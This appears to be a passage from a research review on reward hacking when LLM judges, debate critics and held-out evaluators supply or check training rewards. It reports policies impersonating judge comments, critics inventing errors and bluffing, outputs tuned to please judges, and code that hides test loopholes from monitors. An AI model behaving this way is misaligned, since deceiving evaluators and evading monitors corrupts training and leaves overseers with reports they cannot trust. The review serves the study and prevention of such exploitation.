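TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 6 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.71 and the MCC is 0.74. If the solver learns to fool the judge, which then accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.92 and the MCC falls to 0.29, even though the solver is no better at maths.

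In the run without a critic, reward rose while the judge's MCC declined steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and asserted steps without justifying them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

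With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation habit.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by not having the correct answers. The stable curve matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably let the run without a critic continue into its decline.

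These figures come from only eight runs: three with the judge alone, four with a critic (under different word limits or prompts) and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The schedule also complicates the comparison, because the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. Slower learning could by itself postpone exploitation, which may account for some of the stability. It is a less plausible explanation for the higher peak.

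The researchers paired solvers from one point in training with critics from another to see whether each was still improving. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither gained consistently on the other. Accuracy levelled off below what correct answers achieve, and the researchers don't know why.

Another of their experiments suggests why exploitation is so easy to learn. With only a fifth of the training problems, policies trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, whereas the ability to convince the judge carried over well. This is probably because a judge makes similar errors on many problems, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A policy could therefore learn to exploit the judge from a few training problems and then do so everywhere.

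### Weaker judges, rebuttals and true labels

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the solver trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge, whose performance had already held up with the critique alone.

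The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution when facing the weakened judge, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. The solver's rebuttals became just as aggressive. Accuracy still improved, presumably because bluffs worked better against wrong solutions than right ones.

In a further experiment to find what limits the critic, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with the correct answers in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The policy can evidently learn to recognise many wrong solutions but struggles to convince the judge that they are wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge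 rarely changes its initial view.

Some simpler remedies failed. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions than when it assessed one. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline.

### How the critic came to exploit the judge

In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length, and accuracy collapsed. The critic had stopped the solver from exploiting the judge but had begun to do so itself. This is the clearest case so far of a defence shifting exploitation to another model instead of eliminating it.

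The rules favour the critic because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack in advance. An honest critic also wins less often as the solver improves. If 67% of solutions are correct, it can win about a third of exchanges by pointing out real mistakes. At 90%, it can win only a tenth this way, and it can earn more reward only by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions.

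Instructions did not prevent this. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution, but both led to the same behaviour because the reward was the same. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

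Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to answer wrongly, but the reward soon overrode this instruction, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept fabricating errors, which made the judge less reliable, but the solver's accuracy still rose to a similar peak.

The word limits kept the game balanced, but they can exclude critiques the judge needs, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. They also address only one of the judge's weaknesses. With a 150-word limit, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

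The critic in *RLAC* gets no reward for a persuasive but false objection, because the objection fails an external check. This protection depends on the checker's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the trained policy wrote slightly less accurate biographies than the original model.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also on maths problems and with a weaker judge. Debate made the solver more accurate than it was in a run without a critic, but the judge became worse. Critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with a rebuttal, the critic had the last word. It first agreed with the solver, then attacked when the solver could no longer reply. Accuracy still rose, which can happen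 when the judge rejects many correct answers but an even larger number of wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to the starting point. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, and could judge solutions almost as well as it could solve the problems. Its private reasoning was capped at 768 tokens (roughly 600 words), apparently to leave room for improvement. If a critic already finds most mistakes, further training can teach it little except how to be more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, and updated all of its weights. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has varied these factors one at a time and the main comparison by Wells and colleagues comes from a single random seed.

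In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n sampling instead of training. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then compute which solution would win if the solver chose the best of n solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of m critiques.

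Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, and adding a critic corrected this. A critic gave similar protection on formal proofs. But picking the most damaging of ten critiques worked little better than writing a single critique, so optimizing the critic seemed to help very little.

The average combines results that differed between problems. Selecting critiques helped on half of the ten programming problems, where a good critique could contain a counterexample. One program, for instance, had to compute the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. It used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which someone could fit to the problem's single example. For two arms of length 1, this gives 6. A weak critique miscalculated, reported that 6 was right and left the judge 59% confident in the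 program. A stronger critique gave the correct value, 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero.

The true value is 5. The first step reaches one end. From there, the walk returns to the centre and has an even chance of reaching the other end, so the expected number of further steps E satisfies E = 2 + E/2, which gives E = 4. The judge reached the right verdict through a critique that contained an arithmetic error, so a correct verdict does not prove that the judge checked the argument.

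The finding that a fixed critic is enough conflicts with early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2 nats, and reinforcement learning usually reaches a much larger divergence. A fixed critic can work well until the policy learns what the critic misses, as the declining detection rate in *RLAC* suggests. Arcadia Alignment itself notes that an optimized critic may help only once the solver begins to exploit the fixed one. Best-of-n selection also works on one problem at a time, so it cannot produce a habit like impersonating the judge, which a policy learns across many problems.

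In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied only the judge's verdicts, without optimizing anything. They tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Unlike the critics above, theirs could agree with the solution. In three pairs, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers, as the false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect.

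Two conditions distinguished the successful pairs: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge (gpt-oss-20B) worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised the two sides. The researchers studied only five pairs, so they cannot separate these conditions from general ability. In an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they conclude that the judge must be above a certain level of capability.

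Rebuttals added nothing in their experiments but helped the weakened judge of Kenton and colleagues. Training probably explains the difference. Untrained critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented objections, so the solver had little to rebut. Critics bluff much more when they are trained to win. The type of task also matters, since Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on programming problems and puzzles but did harm on formal proofs.

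| Study | Optimization | Effect on accuracy or verdicts | Exploitation by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on hard maths | Higher and lasting accuracy | Severe without word limits |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on easier maths | Higher accuracy, worse verdicts | Grew during training |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best of up to 20 solutions | Less exploitation by the solver on code and proofs | Little sign of it |
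| Elasky and colleagues | None | Better verdicts in three of five pairs | Rare |

A more elaborate debate game fared worse. In some debates, a dishonest model can break a false claim into many parts and hide the flaw in one that is hard to check. To prevent this, theorists proposed a game in which an estimator gives each part a probability of being true and the prover picks the part where it thinks the estimator is most wrong. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models to play this game on reading comprehension questions. The models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's ideal strategies and those that training can find. Models this small may be unable to play the game, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

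### When the list of errors is the score

A critique can also serve as the reward itself, without a judge weighing it against a defence. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on virtual try-on, where a model edits a photograph so that a person appears to wear a different garment. Many results are acceptable, so there is no ideal image from which to derive a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Errors such as a wrong sleeve length or a broken pattern are easier to name.

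Training did not reduce errors when the reward came from the most straightforward method, in which an LLM judge lists the errors in each image, weights them by severity, and gives a lower reward for a higher total. Images averaged 6.02 weighted errors before training and 6.03 after. The judge's lists were too inconsistent. It found no errors in 24.5% of images and as many as 26 in others, and it could count one flaw several times by describing it in different ways. Under GRPO, a miscount can therefore give the worst image in a group the highest reward.

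The researchers then told the judge to count errors internally and report only a score between 0 and 1 for each of five aspects, such as realism and the fit of the garment.

| Reward | Weighted errors per image |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.02 |
| Explicit list of errors | 6.03 |
| Rubric | 5.60 |
| Single overall score | 5.37 |
| Internal error count | 5.31 |

The internal count did clearly better than the rubric but only slightly better than a single overall score. It did not prevent over-optimization. Errors reached a minimum of 4.80 after 40 training steps and had risen again by step 60, where the table's figures come from. No part of this design learns to find new errors as the policy changes, so the policy can still gain reward from flaws that the judge does not detect.

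The evidence comes from one task. The training judge and the main evaluator were both GPT-5 models, although an evaluator from another model family ranked the methods in the same order. People checked the error measure on 25 examples but did not rate the trained models.

### From mathematics to tasks without an answer

Mathematics suits debate unusually well because a critic can point to a line and the judge can redo the calculation. In an essay or a research plan, a critic can almost always object that the argument lacks nuance or ignores an alternative, and the judge may find this equally convincing whether the work is good or bad. This would shrink the gap between the judge's scores for good and bad work, which the solver depends on to learn. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but empty arguments to be harder to detect in such tasks.

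The policy might also learn to write cautious, vague text that gives the critic nothing to attack. The thin biographies in *RLAC* are a mild example, though the researchers could at least count the missing facts.

Developers would have trouble tuning the method, too. Kenton and colleagues could measure the solver's accuracy, so they knew that unlimited critiques were ruining it. Without correct answers to check against, a developer would see only that the critic was winning more often, which could equally mean that the critic had become better at finding mistakes.

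In one respect, mathematics may understate what critics can do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Even after a critic found a flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. In many open-ended tasks, a flaw is itself a reason for a lower score. If a critic shows that a proposed experiment cannot distinguish between two causes, the judge can mark it down without designing a better one. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will help in this way but have not tested it.

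*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives the critic a different goal, rewarding it only if it names a real weakness, the policy acts on the advice, and the revised text improves on that point. Empty objections should then earn nothing, and alternating updates keep the critic matched to the policy. But an evaluator still has to judge whether the weakness is real and whether the revision is better, and without a checkable answer, the policy and critic could both learn to exploit that evaluator.

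Kenton and colleagues suggest, as a next step, training with a small policy and judge on open-ended tasks and using a more powerful held-out judge as a substitute for ground truth.

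## Training runs checked by evaluators kept out of the reward

Developers already use held-out evaluators in place of ground truth. They compare the score from the evaluator that gives the reward with the score from one that doesn't. If the first keeps rising during training while the second stays flat or falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training evaluator's errors.

### What the difference between two scores measures

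An evaluator's average score is the policy's true quality plus that evaluator's average error. Over any stretch of training, therefore:

- change in training score = change in quality + change in the training evaluator's error
- change in held-out score = change in quality + change in the held-out evaluator's error

Subtracting the held-out judge's score from the training judge's score removes quality, which the developer cannot observe, and leaves only the difference between the judges' errors. Suppose quality rises by 5 points and the policy gains another 20 by exploiting the training judge. If the held-out judge shares none of the training judge's errors, its score rises by 5 points, and the difference of 20 measures the exploitation. If it shares half of them, its score rises by 15, so the difference shrinks to 10 and the developer believes the policy has improved three times as much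 as it has. If it shares all of them, both scores rise by 25, so the check does not detect the exploitation.

For evaluators that simply accept or reject an answer, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy A as

pass rate − A = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, so a policy that is nearly always right has little room to exploit its evaluator. The gap can also widen harmlessly, because a policy that explains its correct answers more clearly will have fewer of them rejected. A developer who has some known answers can rule out this explanation by tracking FPR directly.

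### Two halves of the same preference data

An early version of the check appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and built a set of preference models from each half, using one set for training and the other for checking. Each set had seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

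The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model that gave the reward scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

A split like this detects errors that a preference model learned from the particular comparisons in its half, but not errors that come from something both halves contain, such as annotators' preference for long answers, because the policy then raises both scores. The comparison with PaLM 2 in *Helping or Herding?* illustrates this problem.

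The Anthropic researchers thought it more rigorous to have people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, but this is slow and expensive. When they did this for a later series of models, people's ratings improved considerably during training but did not match the preference models' predictions.

### Exact answers as the check

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school maths problems against eight LLM judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Every few training steps, an exact checker graded the policy's answers to 200 other problems. The table shows some of the pairings, and its last row shows a run rewarded for correct answers.

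| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Share the judge accepts, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were exploited less.

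A flat held-out score can also mean that the training recipe itself produces little improvement, which the runs with correct answers help to check. Those runs raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so that policy's lack of progress under the judges can be attributed to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is therefore weak evidence against that judge, but its collapse to 2% under the weakest judge is clearly strong evidence against the weakest judge.

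The results also depend on how the policy generates its answers. During training it samples each word at random according to its probabilities, and the accuracy of these answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. The held-out test instead took the most probable word each time. Wang tested four of the rising pairings at step 50 and found that random samples had improved by 13 to 23 points in the two main ones, while answers built from the most probable words had hardly changed. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent. A developer who checked only random samples would have seen accuracy rise and might have concluded that the judge was working.

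### Three held-out judges for open-ended answers

Most open-ended tasks have no exact checker, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

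Every 25 steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics. The exploitation rate, described earlier, covers only criteria credited since the previous check and takes their weights into account:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. Counting only new credits excludes what the policy could already do, so the rate reflects what it is currently learning.

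| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions, with the rate starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. The panel scored them higher than the small policy, but a similar share of their new credits was false.

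The rate is the share of new credits that are false, so it can rise even if the number of false credits stays the same. If 40 of 100 new credits are false at one check and 40 of 60 at a later one, the rate goes from 40% to 67% because real gains fell from 60 to 20. However the rate rises, a larger share of what the policy is learning consists of the judge's errors.

The flat 15–21% is harder to interpret. A judge that makes occasional random mistakes will newly credit some criteria wrongly at every check, even if the policy exploits nothing. Some of the panel's rejections may also be wrong, since GPT-OSS-120B matched medical experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 on a 100-point scale, against 79.7 to 80.9). On the other hand, the measure misses errors that even one panel member shares, because all three must reject a criterion for it to count. Such errors can be common. In *Nine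 Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

The trends are more convincing than the levels, and they are supported by an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On it, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gain. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges and stayed stable throughout training. The stronger judge therefore seems to have reduced exploitation without shifting it to other types of error. Each configuration had only one training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

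### Errors in the rubric

The panel and the training judge used the same rubrics, so comparing them could not reveal anything the rubrics left out. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to medical questions from before and after training against the strong judge. The panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

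The judges without a rubric also scored several aspects of each answer from 1 to 7:

| Aspect | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could mislead or ramble. During this run, answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

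The size of the reversal partly depends on the instructions given to the judges without a rubric. They had to score conciseness and look especially for factual errors, both of which count against long answers. People might have tolerated the length better. But the result held in all four main runs, and a stronger training judge reduced it but did not eliminate it. In science, where the policy trained with the stronger judge came closest to matching the untrained model, the judges without a rubric still preferred it on only 37.6% of prompts.

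### A check based on the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
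3. Compute the same average for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the second average to −0.7 and leaves the first unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when the rubric is in its prompt. These answers make a good target because the untrained model, when given the rubric, scored higher with the panel than any trained policy did without it.

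In each of the four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, near the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training score gave no reason to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, using the gap to decide when to stop would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score. Stopping at the highest training score would have lost 0.45–1.81%, so the practical benefit of using the gap was small in these runs.

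The signal misses the same problems as the panel because it depends on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### A policy that also satisfied the held-out judges

The check failed more seriously in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold evaluator and trained smaller Qwen judges on its scores. Some judges reasoned before giving a score, while others scored immediately.

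For policies trained with the non-reasoning judges, the training score rose to its maximum and the gold score eventually fell, which is the usual pattern. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose too, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps, so by this check those runs had succeeded.

The policies also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared their answers with those of another model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, placing it above Gemini 2.5. The researchers then read 100 of its outputs and found that all of them were designed to please a judge instead of serving the user. They revised the gold evaluator's instructions several times to catch this behaviour, but the evaluator still gave the outputs high scores.

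The successful reasoning judges had first been trained to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Judges trained without this step agreed with the gold evaluator almost as closely (85.1 versus 85.9 on a standard agreement scale, for the 4-billion-parameter judges), but policies trained against them got high scores only from the training judge.

Imitation probably passed the gold evaluator's errors on to the training judge, so a policy that exploited one also exploited the other. A better training judge may also resist easy exploits that work on it alone, so that training continues until the policy finds one that works on strong judges generally. If so, improving the training judge makes a held-out judge less useful as a check. The study doesn't separate these explanations. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the study's main results don't show whether a judge from another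 company would have detected the problem.

Public benchmarks graded by an LLM can miss milder exploitation as well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge by giving a bonus to any answer with a chosen feature, so they could track the score with and without the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature crossed set thresholds. Exploitation began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

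One policy that exploited the planted bias scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. On Arena-Hard it scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that its learned habits happened to suit the benchmark's LLM evaluator. In these runs, the instruction-following benchmark, which was close to the training task, was better for detecting the exploitation.

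### How much of an exploit transfers

How well a held-out judge works depends on how many of the policy's new exploits also fool it. Zhou measured this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy that judged its own answers to maths problems. Training raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy, measured by an exact checker not used in training, stayed at about 20%. Other judges then graded the same answers.

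| Judge | False-positive rate before training | After training | Rise as a share of the training judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 35% |

Judges from the same family showed most of the increase, even when they were much larger than the policy. Judges from other families showed less of it, although Gemma started so high that it had little room to rise.

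Llama was the best held-out judge of the four, but it would still have misled a developer. Its error rates imply that its overall pass rate rose from about 54% to 58%, while the training judge's rose by 22 points. The gap between these rises correctly indicates exploitation, but Llama's rise also suggests that the policy improved by about 4 points, when its accuracy had not improved at all.

These figures come from a setting that favours exploitation, because Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by having it answer without reasoning. When the policy could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Zhou also found no exploitation on a set of factual questions that the policy answered well from the start.

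Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found transfer in a different setting. Their policy learned to program in an environment with a loophole that let it pass tests without solving the problem. The policy lost reward whenever an LLM judge detected an output that used the loophole, so it gained by using the loophole in ways the judge missed.

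The training judge's accuracy fell by 43% during these runs. Three judges from other developers, which the policy had never trained against, lost almost as much:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The intervals are wide because the comparison covers only three training seeds, and Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have resisted exploitation. The judges had performed about equally well on a fixed test set before training, so their scores on it did not predict these results. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy when used as training judges.

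Wong and colleagues also simulated judges by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated judges with accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed exploitation at least as well as real judges that were equally or more accurate before training. The researchers estimate that, with 90% accuracy, using the loophole earned an average reward of about 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. As with the randomly reversed rewards described earlier, the errors had no pattern to learn, and they would not transfer to another judge. Training finds systematic errors, which are the ones other language models are most likely to share.

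### Wear on a reused evaluator

A held-out evaluator gives no reward, but its scores still influence the result if the developer uses them to decide when to stop training, which checkpoint to release or which settings to try next. Statisticians know this problem from holdout data, which analysts set aside for testing.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show that an analyst can overfit a holdout set without training on it in the usual sense. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half of them in a holdout set. An analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had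 checked each attribute against the holdout set and so selected those that happened to fit it.

Choosing a checkpoint has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a run has 25 checkpoints whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the held-out evaluator's errors vary independently by the same amount, both normally distributed. The checkpoint with the highest held-out score will appear about 2.8 points better than average, but half of that, 1.4 points, will be error. With 20 such runs, or 500 checkpoints in total, the overestimate rises to about 2.1 points. For K candidates, it grows roughly with the square root of log K, as in the bound for best-of-n selection. This growth is slow, but late in training, when true quality has stopped improving, most of the best checkpoint's apparent advantage may be error.

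Wang does not count the largest average accuracy gain in any pairing, 3.7 points, as an improvement. It was the highest of 20 to 25 checks, and a single check on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

A panel of held-out judges can make such differences look more reliable than they are. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better if they treated the judges' errors as independent, but not once they accounted for shared errors.

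Dwork and colleagues propose revealing as little as possible about the holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the average result on the training data with that on the holdout data. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst sees the holdout result with noise, which uses up part of a fixed budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly showed that the classifier's accuracy was close to chance.

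A second method returns only a yes or no to each question about the holdout set. After k answers, the analyst has seen one of at most 2^k possible sequences, so there are at most 2^k tests they could choose next. If the probability of a misleading result is at most β for any test fixed in advance, it is at most 2^k × β for a test chosen after seeing those answers. With β at one in a million, ten answers raise the limit to about one in a thousand. A developer could apply this by checking only whether the held-out score has fallen by more than a set amount, without looking at the whole curve.

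These guarantees cover only errors that arise because the holdout set is a limited sample. An LLM judge's systematic errors remain the same on any number of fresh prompts. If a developer repeatedly selects checkpoints that a held-out judge overrates, the same judge will overrate them on new prompts too. Only a different evaluator can reveal the mistake, which is a reason to keep one in reserve and use it once, after all decisions have been made.

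### What makes an evaluator independent enough

An evaluator kept out of the reward can still make the same errors as the training judge. In the failures above, the judges had the same kind of training, the same rubric or the same view of the answer. A held-out evaluator is more useful if it reaches its verdict in a different way from the training judge.

Exact checkers work best as held-out evaluators, because a persuasive explanation cannot change whether a number is correct. They still make mistakes, however. Wang examined 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, and found that the checker had misread 5.7% of them. Errors at that rate are tolerable when the checker is only used for evaluation, but a policy could learn to exploit them if the checker supplied the reward.

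People make different errors from language models, and in the worst failure described here, human review of 100 outputs found what two strong judges had missed. But people aren't reliable evaluators for every task. The trials by Wen and colleagues showed that policies trained on a stand-in for human approval can produce wrong answers that people accept more often. People are most useful as a check when the policy was trained against something other than their approval and they have enough time to verify the work.

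A language model can also be more independent if it works from different information. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, and then accept only an exact match. Its false-positive rate on the exploited answers was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution while assessing it. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must reach the same wrong answer, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed the rate at which it gets these problems wrong, about 7% here. When this judge gave the reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout training.

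This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match, so it does not work for essays or medical advice. For open-ended work, the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests at least removing the training rubric from the held-out judge's instructions. Doing so revealed a loss of quality that three stronger judges with the rubric had missed.

Developers should measure the independence of any evaluator they choose. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and model against known answers, because a judge's errors depend on which model it is grading. Training changes the policy, so the developer also has to repeat the calibration late in the run, as Gupta and Joshi advise.

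## Training runs in which the evaluator is patched, randomized or retrained

When a held-out evaluator reveals exploitation, the developer can change the evaluator that gives the reward. The simplest change is to block the outputs that exploit it. How much this helps depends on what else the policy can exploit.

### Which error the policy exploits first

Before training began, Lyu and colleagues predicted this from each pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of times per step that training rewards the pattern at the start. Exposure depends on how often the policy writes the pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

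One of their runs shows why both factors matter. They fine-tuned the starting policy to occasionally write two kinds of worthless answer, then trained it with 256 answers per step.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty claim to have proved the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 256 × 0.0140 × 0.90 = 3.2 |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 256 × 0.0187 × 0.30 = 1.4 |

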